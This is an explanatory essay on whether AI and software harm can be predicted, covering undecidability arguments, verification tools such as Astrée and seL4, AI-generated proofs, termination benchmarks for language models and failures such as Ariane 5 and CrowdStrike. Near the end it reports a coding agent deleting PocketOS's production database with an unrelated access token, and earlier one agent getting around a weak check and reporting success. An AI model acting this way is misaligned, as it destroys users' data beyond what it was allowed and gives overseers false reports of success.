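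Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann conclude that designers should restrict the programs they allow or avoid rules that are non-trivial in this sense. They suggest laws that leave no room for differing opinions, such as always prioritizing a vehicle's passengers. This advice doesn't follow from their definition, because a rule is non-trivial if some available message would break it, however clear the rule is. Building robots that cannot send the forbidden message would help more.

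### Does Rice's theorem apply to harm?

Alfonseca and colleagues also offered a shortcut based on their overly broad version of Rice's theorem, giving "harm humans" and "display superintelligence" as examples of undecidable properties. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, replied that the theorem doesn't in general cover such traits, because it applies only when a trait depends only on a machine's outputs for its inputs.

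Fox gives two reasons to think that safety depends on more than outputs. The first is speed. He imagines an autonomous bus carrying twenty schoolchildren that has less than a second to choose between driving off a cliff, hitting a cyclist and hitting a car full of elderly people. Two programs might choose the same action, but if one takes a minute, the bus goes over the cliff. The second is that a machine can leak information while it works. It might write a secret into its memory, erase it and then produce a harmless answer. Anyone who read the memory before the secret was erased would learn it, even though the output is the same as that of a machine that never stored it.

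He accepts that harm is undecidable if it depends only on outputs, which is how he reads Alfonseca and colleagues' definition. He says the question is open for definitions that also consider speed or inner workings. He is right about Rice's theorem, but the HaltHarm proof doesn't use it, so his objection doesn't affect that proof. The proof does have a separate problem with machines that do harm by being slow.

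Other results close part of the gap that Fox leaves open. They show that requiring a program to finish quickly does not by itself make harm decidable. The software in the railway proof always finishes in linear time, but whether it ever gives the harmful command still depends on whether some other program stops. No algorithm can therefore decide for every program whether it both finishes in linear time and never gives a harmful command.

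A program that must respond within one second, whatever its input, can read only a limited amount of input in that time. If its starting state is known, there are finitely many cases to check, though usually far too many to check one by one.

Fox also quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who wrote that "we would be toast" if people had to work out how to control a highly intelligent machine that was already built. He added that people fortunately don't face that task, because they decide what goes into the machines they build. Fox worries that this advantage is shrinking, since even experts understand little of how the most advanced AI systems work.

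### Building from approved operations

Russell's point suggests controlling how systems are built instead of inspecting them afterwards. Melo, Máximo and colleagues take this approach in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024). They accept that no algorithm can determine whether all the outputs of an arbitrary AI system will be acceptable. They propose starting with a few components proven acceptable and combining them only by operations that preserve that property. This method can produce an unlimited number of systems, each with a proof that its outputs will be acceptable.

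One of their examples is a neural network that estimates the probability that a picture shows a cat. The network might produce 1.3, which is not a probability. The designer can add a last step that changes anything above 1 to 1 and anything below 0 to 0. This guarantees an output between 0 and 1 without any analysis of the network.

They generalise this to a filter, in which a judge function examines each input and output, and the system replaces any rejected output with one the judge is known to accept. The filter works only if the network produces an output. Most networks perform a fixed amount of calculation and then finish. A language model that writes until it produces an end marker might never finish, so developers set a maximum length. But when a program calls the model repeatedly to carry out a task, this outer loop might never end unless somebody limits it too.

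Melo and colleagues also claim that if a system is certain to halt, its other properties are decidable. This is true in their own example because the input has a fixed length of L bits, so a checker can try all 2<sup>L</sup> inputs. The railway software, which always halts, shows that the claim is false when inputs can be any length.

Even a fixed length helps little in practice if the checker has to try every input. Melo and colleagues suggest about 2<sup>80</sup> as a tractable number of possibilities. A computer checking a billion per second would need about 38 million years to try them all, and 80 bits hold only ten characters of text.

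The filter is more promising because it judges one output at a time. Melo and colleagues admit that defining the judge is the main difficulty. For a robot, the judge would have to determine whether a particular motion command, given the robot's sensor readings, will injure someone. That is still hard, but it concerns one command in one situation rather than every possible program.

The requirement that combinations preserve the property is also hard to meet. Suppose a robot can safely put either of two 30-kilogram boxes on an empty shelf that holds 50 kilograms. If the robot puts both there, the shelf may fall on somebody. Proving each command safe separately would not rule this out unless the proofs also included the weight already on the shelf.

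### Does the halting problem rule out moral machines?

Passamonti (2024) reaches a much stronger conclusion in *Why Machines Can't Be Moral*. Despite the title, the argument concerns only machines that reason about right and wrong for themselves, using principles inferred from data about human behaviour. Passamonti gives such a machine a standard question: does action x have a certain moral property, and is x consistent with all the machine's earlier moral commitments? He argues that, because of the halting problem, nobody can guarantee that the machine will always reach an answer. He thinks that an agent without this guarantee is not a moral agent, and illustrates this with a military drone that might fail to decide between two actions.

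The halting theorem rules out a single method that can tell, for every program, whether it will halt. Passamonti misstates this result, writing that machines are inherently incapable of predicting the outcome of their algorithms, and that the only way to learn whether an algorithm will find a solution is to run it. For a program in which nothing repeats, reading the text is enough. The theorem doesn't show that every program is unpredictable, or that any particular moral reasoner is.

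A designer can also guarantee that the drone reaches a decision. Its program could check an action against a finite list of commitments, a process that always ends, or it could have a time limit and a default such as returning to base. Neither method ensures a good decision, but Passamonti's argument is about whether the machine decides at all. His argument fits the machines he has in mind especially badly, because they learn from examples and so would usually be neural networks, which perform a fixed amount of calculation for each output.

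People would also sometimes fail his standard, because they can hesitate until it is too late to act, but we usually still consider them moral agents. Machines may lack moral agency for other reasons, such as having no understanding or no concern for anyone, but the halting problem is irrelevant to those.

### What the proofs leave standing

No algorithm can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether it will ever cause harm. This result holds even if everyone agrees on an exact definition of harm, provided that some of the programs can cause it. The result also requires unlimited memory or inputs of unlimited length. The argument about the contrary robot requires neither, but it applies only to a checker that the robot can consult.

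The impossibility proofs don't show that any particular robot is unverifiable. A factory buying a robot arm needs to know only about that arm and its software, and it can reject a design that nobody can analyse. Englert and colleagues feared that a state whose autonomous weapon had killed unlawfully might cite the halting problem and call the deaths "an unfortunate yet provably unavoidable exception". The theorem doesn't support that excuse, because the state chose the weapon's program and could have insisted on one that its engineers could verify.

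## How do verification tools rule out crashes in particular programs?

Engineers who want to know that a particular program never crashes use a verifier, a tool that tries to prove a stated property of a program. The theorems about halting and crashing still apply, so no verifier can answer correctly for every program. Some print "unknown" when they find no answer. Others warn about crashes that cannot happen, or accept only programs written in a restricted style.

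### Why a sound checker rejects some safe programs

A verifier is sound if it never reports a program as safe when the program can crash under the verifier's stated assumptions. Soundness alone is easy to achieve. A checker that prints "warning" for every program is sound but useless, because it never reports any program as safe.

A sound checker that takes any program as input and always finishes must raise false alarms, which are warnings about failures that cannot occur, on some safe programs. Otherwise it would print "safe" for every program that never crashes and "warning" for every program that can, making it a perfect crash detector, which cannot exist. The checker must warn about infinitely many safe programs, because if there were only finitely many, its author could list them as exceptions and make it perfect.

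Cousot (2007), one of the two founders of the theory behind many such tools, calls this kind of method sound but incomplete. He adds that people usually have to resolve false alarms by reading the code, which is extremely laborious. Many tools avoid that work by reporting only the most likely errors. They help find mistakes, but a program may still contain errors when they report none.

### Interval analysis

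Consider a program whose input can be any number from 0 to 10:

```
x = number from 0 to 10
y = x - 5
q = 100 / y
```

Interval analysis replaces each number with a range containing every value that number could have. Here x lies in [0, 10], so y lies in [−5, 5]. Because that range includes 0, the tool prints a warning. The warning is correct, because the program crashes when x is 5.

If the last line is changed to `q = 100 / (y*y + 1)`, the program cannot crash, because a square is never negative and the divisor is therefore at least 1. The usual rule for multiplying two intervals multiplies their endpoints in every combination and keeps the smallest and largest results, which for [−5, 5] times [−5, 5] are −25 and 25. Adding 1 gives a divisor in [−24, 26], which includes 0, so the tool raises a false alarm.

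The −25 came from multiplying −5 by 5, because the rule treats the two factors as unrelated numbers even though both are y. If the tool's author adds a rule that squares are never negative, the tool computes a range of [0, 25] for y*y and [1, 26] for the divisor. The warning disappears because the tool has now proved the division safe for every x from 0 to 10, including fractions, without trying any of them.

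Splitting the range of y into [−5, 0] and [0, 5] also works, because the ordinary rule gives a square in [0, 25] for each half. But each split doubles the work, and a program with thousands of variables allows a great many splits.

The method is sound because each interval contains every value the variable can take. It may also contain values the variable never takes, and these cause the false alarms. The general theory, abstract interpretation, allows richer descriptions than intervals. École Normale Supérieure's *The Astrée Static Analyzer* gives an example of a program that stores in B whether X is 0, and later divides by X only if B is false. A tool that only keeps a separate range for each variable doesn't record the connection between B and X, so it warns of a division by zero that can't happen. The school's analyser, Astrée, records the connection and prints no warning.

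Loops need special treatment because the analysis has to finish even if the program never does. The tool repeatedly applies the loop's instructions to the intervals. If a counter's range keeps growing, from [0, 1] to [0, 2] to [0, 3], the tool jumps to a much larger range, a step called widening, and checks that another pass through the loop would stay within it. If the jump is too large, the tool raises false alarms further on.

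### Proving that a loop ends

Some programs must be shown to finish, and the usual proof finds a quantity that falls at every step and cannot fall forever. Euclid's method for the greatest common divisor of two positive whole numbers is a good example:

```
while b is not 0:
    r = remainder when a is divided by b
    a = b
    b = r
```

A remainder is never negative and always smaller than the divisor, so b falls in every round without going below 0. Because b is a whole number, it can fall at most as many times as its starting value before it reaches 0 and the loop ends. Starting from 48 and 18, b goes from 18 to 12 to 6 to 0.

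The proof depends on b being a whole number, because a sequence of fractions such as 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on can fall at every step without ever reaching 0. The proof also has to use the machine's own arithmetic. A loop that starts with i at 1 and adds 1 until i is 0 would never end if i were a mathematical integer, but on many processors a counter that passes its largest value wraps round and eventually reaches 0.

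Tools can search for a suitable quantity automatically, and they print "unknown" if they don't find one. In the Collatz program, n doesn't work because it rises from 7 to 22 in one step, and nobody has found a quantity that does. Flight-control software, like a robot's control program, isn't supposed to finish, so engineers instead prove that each round of its main loop finishes.

### Searching for a crash up to a limit

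Bounded model checking looks for a crash directly. The tool sets a limit, say 50 rounds for each loop, and writes out the program as a list of steps without loops. It then turns the list into equations and inequalities that have a solution only if some input causes a crash. For the first division program, they are 0 ≤ x ≤ 10, y = x − 5 and y = 0. A separate program called a solver finds x = 5. For the second program, the last equation is y·y + 1 = 0, which has no solution.

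When the solver finds a solution, the programmer gets an actual input to try, so false alarms are rare. But the search can miss a crash that needs more rounds of a loop than the limit allows, as it could with the marked instruction in the railway software. If the tool can also prove that no loop ever exceeds the limit, then finding no crash is a full proof that none can happen. Otherwise, a crash may still be possible.

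### Astrée and the Airbus flight controls

Developers began work in November 2001 on Astrée, a tool meant to prove that programs written in C contain no run-time errors, such as dividing by zero or reading past the end of an array. Two years later it proved this, without human help, for the primary flight-control software of the Airbus A340. The program had 132,000 lines, and the analysis took 1 hour 20 minutes on an ordinary PC. Airbus then used Astrée on the A380's software before the aircraft's first flight in April 2005.

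Astrée works on flight-control code partly because it accepts only programs that don't request new memory while running and have no procedures that call themselves. Its developers also added rules for calculations common in this code, such as smoothing a sensor signal. École Normale Supérieure puts the typical false-alarm rate of general-purpose analysers at 10% to 20% of a program's basic operations. Even a rate of 1% would leave engineers with 1,000 false alarms to read in a program with 100,000 operations.

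Delmas and Souyris, in *Astrée*, describe how Airbus engineers got rid of the false alarms in another control program, of about 200,000 lines. Each run took about six hours, and the first produced 467 alarms. Many came from one frequently used piece of code, where widening made the ranges grow by a factor of 200 or more. Astrée's developers supplied an option to widen half as often, which reduced the number of alarms to 327.

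Many of the remaining alarms came from a function that looks up values in a table and divides by the difference between two neighbouring entries. In the case the engineers examined, neighbouring entries always differ by more than 1, but the analysis had merged all the positions in the table and so could not rule out a difference of 0. The engineers set Astrée to analyse each position separately, much like splitting the range of y above, and the number of alarms fell to 11.

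One of those 11 was a real problem. The program tests that two inputs are each at least 25, then divides 460,800 by their sum. But the inputs come from outside the program and can change at any moment, and the program reads them again for the division. Both could have fallen to 0 since the test. A programmer who knew to test for zero before dividing might well have thought this code was safe.

Delmas and Souyris report that the count finally reached zero. They insist that somebody has to investigate every alarm, because one error can hide another. After warning about a possible write past the end of an array, Astrée treats the program as stopping there if the write is out of bounds. In reality, the write might change a divisor to 0 and crash the program on the next line, and Astrée would print no warning about that second error.

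The result also depends on facts that the engineers typed in. They gave the minimum and maximum of every input and an upper limit on how many times the main loop runs, and they specified that sines and cosines lie between −1 and 1. They also rewrote some low-level routines in C and removed others. If a sensor delivered a value outside its declared range, the proof would not cover what happened next.

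The method has worked less well on programs in which several tasks run at once and interrupt one another. Astrée's developers built AstréeA for these programs and tried it on 1.6 million lines of Airbus code. The French research agency ANR reports in *Ingénierie Numérique et Sécurité* that after four years AstréeA could analyse the whole program, but with many alarms.

### Machine-checked proof and the seL4 kernel

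Interval analysis can show that a program doesn't crash, but it usually can't show that the program does what it is meant to do. To show that, somebody has to write a specification and prove that the program meets it. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) explains that engineers often state such theorems as {P} C {Q}, where C is a piece of code. This means that if P is true before C runs, Q is true afterwards. For the second division program, P could be "x is between 0 and 10" and Q could be "q is between 3 and 100".

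A person writes the proof in a proof assistant such as Isabelle, Lean or Coq (now called Rocq), which checked the busy beaver proof. The person can use any insight into why the program works. Most of the effort usually goes into invariants, statements that stay true however long the program runs, like the one about even numbers that showed a counter never reaches 7.

The best-known program with such a proof is seL4, an operating-system kernel. A kernel controls the hardware directly, so if it crashes, everything else on the computer stops. The seL4 team first described what the kernel should do, then described in more detail how it should do it, and finally wrote the C program. They proved that the C program does only what the detailed description allows, and that the detailed description allows only what the first description allows. They also proved that, if their assumptions hold, every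 request to the kernel finishes and the kernel never crashes.

The seL4 kernel has 8,700 lines of C, of which the proof covers 7,500, according to Trustworthy Systems, the research group that built it. The proof is 200,000 lines long, or about 3,500 printed pages. Designing, programming and verifying the kernel took about 25 person-years, including new research and tools. Writing the kernel took little more than two of those person-years.

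The team also made the kernel easier to verify by avoiding parts of C that are hard to reason about and allowing interruptions only at a few chosen points. Testing and student projects had found 16 mistakes before verification of the C code uncovered 144, many of them simple slips such as typing errors.

According to the seL4 project, nobody has found a departure from the specification in the verified code since the team finished the proof in 2009, despite constant testing and more than ten years of use. People have found defects in every kind of code that the proof leaves out. This makes the claim more convincing, because the same developers work on both parts and testing would presumably have exposed similar mistakes in either.

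seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what could still go wrong. The proof takes for granted about 340 lines of assembly code (instructions written directly for the processor) on ARM chips, and about 1,200 lines that start the kernel. It also requires that other devices don't overwrite the kernel's memory, and that the processor works correctly. Google's finding that about one chip in 1,000 can silently miscalculate shows that the last assumption sometimes fails. On some processors the team no longer has to trust the compiler, because an automatic tool checks the finished machine code against the C program.

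### Languages that exclude some crashes

A programming language can rule out certain crashes before anyone attempts a proof. In C, a program can try to read the tenth item of a five-item list, and the processor will read whatever is in memory at that place. In many other languages, the computer first checks that the position is in the list. The Rust compiler also rejects programs that might use memory after releasing it. Like a sound verifier, it therefore rejects some programs that would have run without a problem.

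These rules don't remove every crash. When a Rust program divides a whole number by 0 or asks for an item beyond the end of a list, it stops with an error message, which is safer than continuing with invalid data. SPARK, a restricted form of the language Ada, has a verifier that tries to prove before the program runs that these errors can't happen.

Proof assistants such as Rocq and Agda use even stricter languages. They reject any function unless they can verify that it always finishes, because a function that ran forever could be used to "prove" a false statement. Programmers may have to rewrite a function that does finish to make the reason it finishes explicit.

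### What AI has done to the cost of proofs

Few programs have proofs like seL4's because, according to *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026), people have had to write them by hand. Language models can now write many of these proofs. Any mistakes a model makes matter less here than in most of its work, because the proof assistant rejects any step that doesn't follow.

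*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) reports that two people directed AI agents that verified the kernel of xv6, a small operating system for teaching, in 102 days. They spent less than $3,000 on subscriptions to Anthropic's Claude and also rented several cloud computers. They wrote about 160,000 words of instructions. Half of their messages were 13 words or fewer, such as a request to finish a particular proof. In the longer ones, they mostly told an agent which abstraction to use.

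Even if both people worked on nothing else, they spent less than seven person-months, compared with 25 person-years for seL4. This comparison somewhat overstates the agents' advantage, because the seL4 team had to invent much of its method, while the agents could build on two decades of published work. A flat-rate subscription may also cost less than the computing it pays for. But these reasons are unlikely to explain all of a fortyfold difference.

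*Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* (Xu, Ong and colleagues, 2026) gives a much higher estimate for a kernel. It counts about 70,000 statements to prove in seL4, or 140,000 including those later revised. At $12.60 each, the average cost of one AI prover on other problems, the proofs would cost between $0.9 million and $1.8 million. This estimate is rough because many statements about a kernel are routine and should cost less to prove, while the prover would probably fail on some of the hard ones, since it solved only 54% of a well-known set of university competition problems.

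Their own agent edits a proof as a tree of steps instead of as lines of text, so it spends less effort finding its place after each change. It proved 89.2% of the statements in a set taken from program verification. It cost 2.3 to 4.7 times less than an agent from Amazon on problems that both solved.

Whole programs are harder to verify than separate statements, because one missing proof leaves the program unverified. The benchmark *Vero* (2026) gives agents 43 software projects. When OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had to write both the code and the proofs, it completed 27 projects at its highest effort setting, at $106 each. At medium effort, it spent a third as much in total but completed only two, at $464 each. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 completed eight, at $248 each. More than half of the spending is estimated, because many runs hit the time limit before their usage was reported, so only the large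 differences in cost are meaningful.

The cost of verification was still falling in October. *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (Yao, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) reports an agent with the best success rate on five benchmarks, including *Vero*, and up to 100% on two of them. It cost up to 30.9% less than its strongest competitor. Finding the proofs still takes most of the machine time. In *Function Contracts and Beyond* (2026), which applied agents to C libraries, it took over 82%.

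Proof also adds to the work of everyday repairs. *SWE-Proof* (2026) measured how much text agents read while fixing real software faults. An agent working without verification read about 200,000 tokens (word fragments) per attempt, while one that also had to write a specification and prove its fix correct read about 438,000. That increase is modest for a proof, if the specification is right.

That last condition has become the weak point. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes a collection of security software that AI agents wrote and verified in SPARK. The verifier confirmed 49,280 statements, and the cost of this level of assurance fell by a factor of roughly 20 to 40. Yet some defects survived. One encoder worked for only one of its possible settings. A routine for deriving encryption keys swapped two things and still passed every check, because the specification didn't rule that out.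 In another case, an agent got around a weak check and reported success. A person who writes a proof by hand spends months thinking about what the program is for and may notice that the specification is wrong, but that opportunity is lost when proofs take little effort to produce.

### Ariane 5 and a number that did not fit

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its launch. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the inquiry board's report, traced the loss to a single conversion in the software of the inertial reference system, the unit that measures the rocket's position and movement. The software tried to turn a 64-bit number into a 16-bit whole number, which can be no larger than 32,767, and the conversion failed because the value was too large.

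The number depended on the rocket's horizontal speed. The software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4, whose early flight path could never produce a value that high. Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed five times faster. The conversion was also part of a routine that had no purpose after lift-off. On Ariane 4, the routine allowed a quick restart if somebody halted the countdown in the last few seconds, and the engineers kept it for Ariane 5 because they didn't want to change software that had worked on Ariane 4.

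The program was in Ada, so the unit's computer detected the error instead of continuing with a wrong number. The specification required the unit to shut down after any such error and leave the work to its backup. Switching to a backup makes sense when a part breaks, but this backup ran the same software and had failed in the same way a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer then read the unit's error report as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go.

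Interval analysis would have raised an alarm about the overflow if the engineers had given the tool the speeds of Ariane 5. Given the speeds of Ariane 4, it would have calculated a range that fits in 16 bits and reported that the code was safe, which was correct for Ariane 4. But the project partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 flight path out of the unit's specification, so a proof based on that specification would not have covered Ariane 5.

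With no speed limits, a sound tool would have warned about the conversion, and somebody might have dismissed the warning. The engineers had already done a similar analysis by hand. They found seven variables that could cause this error and protected four. They left the other three unprotected to keep the computer's workload below 80%, reasoning that these values were physically limited or had a large margin of safety. The Board found no evidence that anyone had checked this reasoning against flight-path data. It recommended that the project verify the range of every variable in the flight software and write down every hidden assumption about the equipment.

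### CrowdStrike and the twenty-first field

The security company CrowdStrike makes a program called Falcon, part of which runs inside the Windows kernel. The company regularly updates it with files of patterns for recognising attacks. On 19 July 2024, one of these files crashed Windows computers around the world. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the definition for this type of pattern listed 21 fields, but Falcon's code supplied only 20 values to compare with them.

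The mismatch had existed since February but did no harm at first, because every earlier pattern had a wildcard in the last field. A wildcard matches anything, so Falcon never had to look up the 21st value. The 12 automated test cases also used a wildcard there. One of the patterns in the July file required a specific value in that field. Falcon, which is written in C++, read past the end of its list of 20 values and tried to use what it found there as a memory address. The address was invalid, and because the error happened inside the kernel, Windows crashed.

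CrowdStrike's checker, the Content Validator, examined the file before release and approved it. It compared the file's patterns with the definition, which listed 21 fields, and they matched. A machine-checked proof that the validator followed the definition could have succeeded without preventing the crash. So could a proof about Falcon that assumed every approved file was harmless. A useful proof would have had to cover the validator and Falcon together, or show that no file could crash Falcon.

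The second of these is easy once the program contains the right test. On 25 July CrowdStrike added a test that compares the field's position with the length of the list before each read, much like the test for zero in the division program. With that test in place, a verifier can prove the read safe without any information about the files. Another new check compares the number of fields with the number of values when the company builds the program, so the original mistake would now stop the build.

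CrowdStrike also began releasing new patterns to small groups of computers first and withdrawing them if those computers crash. This doesn't require predicting crashes, but the company discovers a fault only after the pattern has crashed someone's computer.

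## Can a software agent foresee what a command will do?

A software agent can foresee what a command will do if it has correct descriptions of both the command and the computer, but it rarely has both. The agent is a program that chooses commands to reach a goal set by a person. Airbus verified its flight software in advance, but engineers can't do the same with an agent's commands because the agent chooses them while it works.

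Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)*, raised this problem when such agents were new. In one of their examples, a user tells an agent to bring disk use below 90%. Every command works and the agent meets the goal, but it does so by deleting the only copies of some LaTeX files, the source text of scientific papers. Weld and Etzioni proposed a test that an agent could apply to each command before adding it to a plan.

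### The dont-disturb constraint

The test uses a dont-disturb constraint, a condition that the agent must never make false. For the disk example, the condition C is "f is on tape, or f is a file", where f stands for any name, so one constraint covers the whole disk. A sequence of actions satisfies the constraint if, for every f that met C at the start, C is still true after each action.

A dont-disturb constraint doesn't require the agent to repair anything that was already wrong. If the condition is that nobody else can read Gore's files, and one of them is readable at the start, the agent may leave that file alone. Dont-disturb constraints can never contradict each other, because an agent that does nothing satisfies them all. Ordinary constraints, which require conditions to hold, can contradict each other, and whether they do is undecidable.

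Suppose the agent considers the command `rm paper.tex`, which deletes that file. Its description of the command lists one effect, that paper.tex is no longer a file. The agent compares this effect with C and finds that the second half of C would become false. C would then hold only if its first half is true, which requires paper.tex to be on tape. Otherwise, the deletion breaks the constraint. Weld and Etzioni give the agent four possible repairs.

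- **Disavow:** If the effect was already true at the start, the agent may add the command. This would apply if paper.tex didn't exist, but it does.
- **Confront:** Some effects occur only under a certain condition, and the agent can make sure that the condition is false. Moving a file, for example, overwrites another file only if the new name is already taken. Deletion has no such condition, so this repair fails too.
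- **Evade:** The agent can keep C true in another way, by copying paper.tex to tape before deleting it.
- **Refuse:** The agent drops the command and looks for another way to free space.

The agent must either archive the paper or leave it alone. If every way of freeing space would break the dont-disturb constraint, the agent must disobey the user, because such constraints take priority over orders.

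### Why the check is cheap

The time for each check is proportional to e × c, where e is the number of effects in the command's description and c is the number of parts in the constraint. For `rm paper.tex`, e is 1 and c is 2. Even with a thousand constraints of this size, a computer would finish almost at once. Finding a plan that passes can take much longer, and Weld and Etzioni warn that the search may never end.

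The check takes little computation because it looks up a command's effects in a description that somebody has already written, instead of working them out. Weld and Etzioni assume that this description lists every change the command makes and that the effects are completely predictable. They also assume that the agent has complete and correct information about the starting state, and that nothing else changes the computer while the agent works.

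These assumptions matter even in the disk example. If a colleague saves a new paper after the agent has started, the constraint doesn't protect it. At the start, no file had the paper's name and the paper was not on tape, so C was false for that name, and the agent may delete the paper.

The descriptions are harder still to get right. In the case of the deleted price list, the description of `rm` would have to include the billing program's crash at midnight. Some commands also start other programs, and no general method can list everything an arbitrary program will do. Weld and Etzioni named a static world and complete information as the most important assumptions to weaken.

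The condition can also be too weak. An agent could free the space by emptying paper.tex instead of deleting it. This would destroy the paper, but C would still be true because the file would still exist. A year-old copy on tape would also satisfy C, even if the author had written more since.

### Language models and the halting question

A language model learns what programs usually do from large amounts of code and text, so it doesn't need a hand-written list of effects. *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such models can tell whether a program stops, using 2,328 C programs from the 2025 edition of SV-COMP, a competition for verification tools. About two thirds of the programs stop on every input, and the rest run forever on at least one.

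The models could answer "terminates", "does not terminate" or "unknown". If they answered "does not terminate", they also had to prove it with a graph of the program's states containing a cycle that the program can repeat forever. The verification tool UAutomizer then checked the proof.

The competition penalizes wrong answers heavily. A correct "terminates" scores 2 points, and a correct "does not terminate" scores 1, but only with a valid proof. "Unknown" scores 0. A wrong "does not terminate" loses 16 points. A wrong "terminates" loses 32, because somebody might then install a program that hangs.

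If a model's answer "terminates" has probability p of being right, its expected score is 2p − 32(1 − p), or 34p − 32. This is above zero only if p exceeds 32/34, or about 94%. A less confident model scores better on average by answering "unknown", because one wrong "terminates" cancels 16 correct ones.

Each model answered every question 20 times. Sultan and colleagues scored both single answers and a vote in which ten answers had to agree, with any disagreement counting as "unknown". The highest possible score was 4,079.

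| System | Single answer | Vote of ten |
|---|---|---|
| PROTON (verification tool) | 3,685 | – |
| GPT-5 | 3,211 | 3,520 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2,737 | 3,448 |
| UAutomizer (verification tool) | 3,334 | – |
| Qwen3 | 225 | 2,895 |
| AProVE (verification tool) | 2,219 | – |
| GPT-4o | −5,145 | 546 |

With voting, only PROTON, the best specialised tool, scored higher than GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Voting helped the weaker models most. Qwen3's score rose by 2,670 points because voting turned many of its wrong answers into "unknown". The models used more expensive computing than the tools, so the scores don't compare them at equal cost.

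These scores are consistent with the halting theorem, and they show that a general-purpose model can judge many practical programs about as well as software designed for the task. Both leading models date from 2025, so newer ones would probably do better.

The models' proofs were much less reliable than their verdicts. When the models correctly answered that a program doesn't terminate, only 41.4% of GPT-5's proofs and 40.7% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's were valid. At that rate, a model has to be about 97.5% sure for "does not terminate" to be worth answering. Sultan and colleagues used only one proof checker, whereas the competition accepts a proof if any of several checkers does, so the official figure might be higher. Most rejected proofs had the right format but described a run the checker did not accept.

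The models did not have to prove that a program terminates, although wrongly saying that it does loses the most points. A user who is told that a program terminates can judge that answer only by the model's record on other programs. Even PROTON relies partly on what Sultan and colleagues call "high-confidence" checks when it reports that a program terminates.

The models also made more mistakes on longer programs. GPT-5 made almost none on simple loops but failed on 15% of one group of programs that run several tasks at once. This is a concern for agents because the computers they work on usually run many programs at the same time.

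A model's guess is more useful if it comes with something a tool can check. *Ranking Function Generation with LLMs for Termination* (2026) uses language models to propose a quantity that falls each time a loop repeats, which can be used to prove that the loop ends. The method wasn't tested on the full competition set because running models on it would cost too much. PROTON, UAutomizer and AProVE were again the top three termination tools in the 2026 competition.

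### Predicting a run line by line

*CWM* (2025) describes the Code World Model, a 32-billion-parameter model that Meta's FAIR CodeGen team trained on records of what happens when programs run. The team ran more than 120 million Python functions and recorded the local variables before and after each line. If the three-line division program were given 0, the record would show n = 0, then the line `q = 100 / n`, then an error. The model can write a record like this for a new function without running it.

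In two tests, the variables the model predicted were exactly right at 96% to 97% of the steps, and it gave the correct final result for 88% and 94% of the functions. It also judged whether 230 Python programs, half of which run forever, would stop. It scored about 94% when it could reason at length first, but only 37% when it had to answer immediately. Always answering "terminates" would have scored 50%.

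Qwen3-32B, another company's model, also reached 94% with reasoning, so Meta's records may not explain the result. The scoring was also slightly generous. If a program ran forever on some input, the model got credit for naming any input that kept the program running for more than five seconds.

The records have a serious gap for an agent about to run a command, because the team chose to "disregard global variables and external side effects", which include deleted files. The team also trained the model on three million sessions in which an agent typed commands and received the computer's responses. But a successful `rm` normally prints nothing, so a model can predict the response perfectly without predicting what the user has lost.

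More recent models predict the results of commands more directly. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trains a language model to predict exactly what a Linux terminal will show after certain keystrokes and instructs it to track side effects. Before a machine-learning program runs, *MLE-World* (2026) predicts its output and the type of any error. It also computes a confidence score, which an agent could use to decide whether to run a program or ask for help. That would be safe only if the score were accurate, meaning that programs with a score of 94% succeeded about 94% of the time.

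*Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (2026) gave models a program and the exact rules of its language, and asked whether the program would finish or stop on an error. Openly available coding models did best on short programs written by people. Their accuracy dropped sharply when the programs were longer or the rules were changed, for example by swapping the meanings of keywords. The models apparently relied on what they had learned about ordinary programming languages instead of following the rules they were given.

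*Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces* (2026) found that models erred mostly by missing violations. On programs of 101 to 400 lines, most models still did well at confirming that a correct program had the required property, but they became much worse at detecting when a program violated it. This is the more dangerous error for an agent, because an agent that misses a violation would go ahead with the harmful command.

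### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use to manage their bookings. On 24 April 2026, the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as an agent, deleted the company's production database, the one its customers were using. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described what happened in a post on X, and Railway, which hosted the data, published its own account.

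According to Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the agent was doing a routine job in staging, a separate version of the service for testing. It found that some login details didn't match and tried to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage. It used an access token from an unrelated file, which Crane had created to manage web addresses. One request deleted the volume in nine seconds.

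When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. It had not checked whether the production service used the same volume or read Railway's documentation. A language model writes such an explanation after the event, so it's weak evidence of what led to the deletion. But Railway's account fits it. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that nobody had told the agent to delete a database, and that the agent treated deletion as a reasonable step towards fixing an unrelated problem.

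Railway's computers accepted the token, so in that sense the agent had permission. The rules in its prompt prohibited destructive commands in Git, a system that stores earlier versions of files, unless the user asked for them. Crane concluded that such rules are only advice, and that the service receiving a command has to enforce the limits.

Predicting the immediate result was easy, since a request to delete a volume deletes it. The agent needed to find out what was on the volume and who was using it. A dont-disturb constraint would have helped only if the agent's description of the computer had included those facts.

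A token limited to the staging environment would have prevented the deletion, whatever the agent guessed, because Railway's computers would have rejected the request. Crane complained that Railway's tokens could not be restricted, but Abdelwahab lists several kinds, including some that work only within one project or environment. He admits that this token had the widest access possible and that Railway's website didn't make the choice clear.

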